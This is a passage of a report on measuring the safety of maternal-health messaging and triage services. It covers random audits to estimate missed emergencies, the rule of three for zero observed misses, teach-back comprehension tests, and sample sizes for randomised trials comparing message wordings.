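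At Noora Health, which uses the triage system TRACE, nurses still answer routine questions themselves, so they have some chance of noticing an emergency that TRACE missed. But *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* gives a rate only for false alarms in live use, not for missed emergencies. At PROMPTS, staff once checked every suggested reply before it went out, according to Gavi, but the software now answers routine questions itself.

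A random audit fills the gap. Each month, the operator draws a random sample of the messages that the software treated as routine, and clinicians label them without seeing the software's decision. Let U be the number of routine messages, n the number audited and m the number of emergencies found among them. Then

estimated recall = caught / (caught + U × m / n)

Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages a month, 7% of them emergencies, and makes errors at the rates in MATRI's triage test. It flags 18,600 messages, of which 6,200 are real emergencies, and treats the other 81,400 as routine. Clinicians audit 600 of the routine messages and find 6 emergencies. At that rate, the service would have missed about 814 emergencies that month and caught about 88% of the total (its recall).

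With only 6 cases found, the true recall could plausibly be from 78% to 95%. Auditing 2,400 messages and finding 24 cases would narrow the range to 84% to 92%. At a minute per message, the smaller audit takes 10 hours a month and the larger one takes 40.

Labelling errors can greatly distort estimated recall when misses are rare. If the auditors wrongly label 2% of harmless messages as emergencies, they will count about 18 misses instead of 6, and estimated recall will fall to 72%. Noora's clinicians often disagreed about labels, so a senior clinician should review every suspected miss. Mixing in some flagged messages would also keep the auditors from assuming that every message is routine.

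The operator might prefer to audit suspicious messages, such as those that scored just below the cut-off. Suppose that a tenth of the routine messages are suspicious and contain half the misses. Auditing 300 of them and 300 of the rest would find about 17 misses instead of 6, which gives clinicians more mistakes to learn from. But this would not make the estimate of recall more precise, because most of the uncertainty is about the other nine-tenths.

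Telephone services already audit their calls for safety. Belgium's out-of-hours number, 1733, took 11,622 calls in six months of 2018, and operators categorised 756 of them as "unwell for no clear reason". *The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium* (Schoenmakers, Delmeiren and colleagues, 2021) audited a random 180 of those calls for safety and efficiency. The vaguest category is a sensible place to look, since maternal health assistants also have the most trouble with vague messages.

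MATRI's developers review live conversations every week for possible missed emergencies, needless escalations and technical faults. They use the reviews to find recurring failures and do not try to estimate how often failures occur.

An audit can find only the emergencies that are visible in the text. A clinician who reads "my head aches and my feet are swollen" knows no more about the woman's sight than the software did. To find the emergencies an audit misses, the operator has to learn what happened to the patients afterwards. In England, *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) compared the advice given in 98,946 calls with whether the patient went to an emergency department or was admitted to hospital within 24 hours.

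That method needs linked electronic records, which many clinics in poorer countries lack. It would also miss the worst cases of false reassurance, since a woman who stays at home with dangerously high blood pressure leaves no hospital record. An operator could instead phone a random sample of the women whose messages it treated as routine a few days earlier, and ask whether they got worse, where they went for care and what the clinic found.

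An operator should count people who do not answer its calls as unknown, because a woman in hospital may be unable to pick up. Asking by message would miss even more people. In the Nigerian service described in *Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints*, 26.6% of the pre-approved messages failed when the mother had no earlier message on record.

### What "no misses so far" means

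Sometimes a check finds no missed emergencies at all. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n emergencies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, and it is close to

3 / n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to doctors who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have seen more than 30 cases. If an assistant has handled 300 emergencies without missing one, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. A service that receives 1,000 emergencies a day could then be missing about ten of them.

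Here n is the number of emergencies, not the number of messages. If 7% of messages are emergencies, 300 messages contain about 21. Even if the assistant misses none of them, its true miss rate could still be 13%. An operator would need about 4,300 messages to see 300 emergencies.

The cases must also be independent. In one test of strokes, meningitis and similar illnesses, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in all 128 responses, and the rule would put its miss rate below 2.3%. But the responses came from repeated versions of a few cases, so the result is weak evidence about other illnesses. The Indian screening assistant in *SIM-UT* stopped enrolling people who should have been excluded or referred. With 36 such scenarios, the rule gives a limit of about 8%, but this also needs caution because the developers had used the same scenarios to improve the assistant.

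Finding no harm is reassuring only if someone looked for it carefully. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who study the harms of treatments, advises readers to ask how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked. An operator that reports no complaints usually hasn't looked for harm.

### Asking women what they would do

A safe message can still fail if the patient misunderstands it. Nurses often check understanding with teach-back, in which they explain something in simple words, ask the patient to restate it in their own words, correct any mistakes and repeat until the patient has it right. *Using the teach-back method to improve postpartum maternal-infant health*, a randomised study of women with limited maternal health literacy, stresses that patients should not feel ashamed of getting it wrong. The nurse can present the exercise as a check on how well the nurse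 explained it.

The best evidence about teach-back by phone comes from *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back* (Morony, Weir and colleagues, 2018), which took place at an Australian helpline for pregnancy and early parenthood. The researchers trained 15 nurses in two groups, two weeks apart, so that each nurse took calls before and after training. Interviewers who did not know about the training phoned 637 callers, typically about eight days after their call.

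Callers' ratings of whether they had enough information rose over the seven weeks, but the researchers could not attribute any of the rise to teach-back. Among the 127 callers with low health literacy, those whose nurse had been trained had 2.7 times the odds of strongly agreeing that they knew what steps to take, though this result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The trained nurses became much more confident that callers understood them, even though the callers' own ratings did not clearly show a benefit from the training, so an operator should not use its staff's impressions as a measure of understanding.

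These callers also differed from users of a rural text service. Most of those with low health literacy had been to university, and more than half spoke a language other than English at home.

Wider reviews disagree about how much teach-back helps. *Teach-back*, a systematic review, found benefits in 95% of studies, but most of those studies tested learning immediately afterwards. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* cites a newer analysis of adult patients that found no consistent effect on knowledge, but found that patients felt more capable and followed advice better.

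An operator can use the same idea to test a message before sending it to anyone who is ill. The test does not have to teach anybody, so the doubts about lasting benefit matter less. A researcher plays or reads out the message and asks, "Your neighbour is eight months pregnant and gets this. What should she do, and when?" For the headache message, a correct answer includes getting her blood pressure checked today, even if the pain has gone. Asking "Did you understand?" is useless because almost everyone says yes.

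A small test finds most serious problems. If a share s of women would misread the message, the chance that at least one of n testers does so is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. A test with 30 women therefore has a 96% chance of revealing a mistake that one in ten would make. The testers have to include women who cannot read, and these women should hear the message as they normally would, read aloud by a relative or a synthetic voice. The operator could also ask the relative to pass the message on, then compare the relative's version with the original.

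Operators can use phone surveys to test what larger numbers of users have learned. In the PROMPTS trial, women's knowledge of danger signs improved for pregnancy but not for the period after birth or for newborns, according to Innovations for Poverty Action. An operator can use results like these to decide which messages to rewrite.

An operator can also send quizzes by text. *One-way SMS and healthcare outcomes in Africa*, a review of randomised trials, describes a study that tested 756 young women in Ghana with 24 true-or-false questions about reproductive health. Those who received messages scored 11% higher than the control group, and those who received messages with a quiz scored 24% higher. The quiz probably taught them something. True-or-false scores need careful interpretation, because someone who guesses every answer will get about half of them right.

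### Comparing two wordings

A woman may understand a message and still not go to the clinic. To learn which wording gets more women there, an operator can randomly assign women to one of two versions and count how many in each group receive care. Health programmes have done this for years, mostly for HIV.

A South African trial with 2,533 participants sent people no texts, or three or ten texts that were either motivational or informational, and counted how many had an HIV test. *The State of Digital Interventions for Demand Generation* reports that ten motivational messages did better than ten informational ones, but *Demand creation for HIV testing services* gives figures that favour informational messages, at 35.2% against 32.6% for motivational ones. Because of this conflict, the trial is more useful as an example of method than as a guide to wording. In Johannesburg, researchers randomised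 people who had taken home an HIV self-test to one of two sets of reminders, and registered in advance the outcomes they would measure (*HIV self-test reporting using mHealth platforms*).

An operator has to measure whether its messages lead people to get care. *The effectiveness of demand creation interventions for voluntary male medical circumcision* describes a trial that sent men texts about circumcision, which reduces the risk of HIV. Of the men who received texts, 53% contacted a counsellor for more information, compared with 19% of those who did not, but the texts had no clear effect on how many had the operation. Counting only those contacts would have made the texts look successful. MATRI's pilot has so far measured only messages, although its team also plans to compare self-reported health behaviour, according to Xu, Jha and Gottron in *Building a Maternal Health Chatbot*. The Nigerian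 service measured only whether messages were delivered, read and answered.

A trial for the headache could compare these two texts:

- "Your headache can mean dangerous high blood pressure. Get it checked today, even if the pain stops. If pain is severe or your sight blurs, go to hospital now."
- "Get your blood pressure checked today, even if the pain stops. If pain is severe or your sight blurs, go to hospital now."

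The first message gives an uncertain reason for the check, and the second gives no reason. Both send the woman for the same check, so both groups get the advice. Clinicians could hardly approve a third group that received "this may be normal". The trial would include women more than 20 weeks pregnant who text about a headache, and exclude anyone who has already mentioned a sign that she needs to go to hospital immediately. Software would randomly assign each woman to one of the messages the first time she writes, and send her the same version if she writes again.

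Three days later, an interviewer who does not know which text the woman received would ask her whether anyone had measured her blood pressure by the end of the day after the text. Staff would check a random subset of answers against clinic records, because women in earlier studies reported far more care than their cards showed.

The number of women needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is about

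7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who get the check. The operator would have to measure the starting share in a pilot. Million Lives Club's *PROMPTS* puts the share of flagged high-risk mothers who get hospital care at 90%, but many of them had a nurse's call, and the figure comes from a promotional page. The table assumes that 60% of women go with the weaker text and that interviewers reach 80% of participants.

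| Share who go, weaker and stronger text | Women needed per group | Total to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | 350 | 900 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | 3,700 |
| 60% and 62% | 9,300 | 23,300 |

The middle row is probably the most useful target, though even that may be optimistic. In *Text Messaging to Improve Attendance at Post-Operative Clinic Visits*, 65% of men who received reminders came back to the clinic, compared with 60% of those who received none. Changing the wording of a message would normally have a smaller effect. In Uganda, adding a planning prompt to a calendar was associated with an increase in HIV testing from 74.9% to 77.1%.

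A service that received 30 eligible messages a day could enrol 3,700 women in about four months, but enrolling 23,300 would take more than two years. Testing whether the better wording depends on how easily women read would require roughly four times as many women, so several services might have to run the trial together.

The interviewer should also ask each woman what the text told her to do and, if she did not go, why not. If women in both groups can repeat the instruction and those who stayed at home mostly say the fare stopped them, the operator can stop rewriting the message and spend the money on transport.
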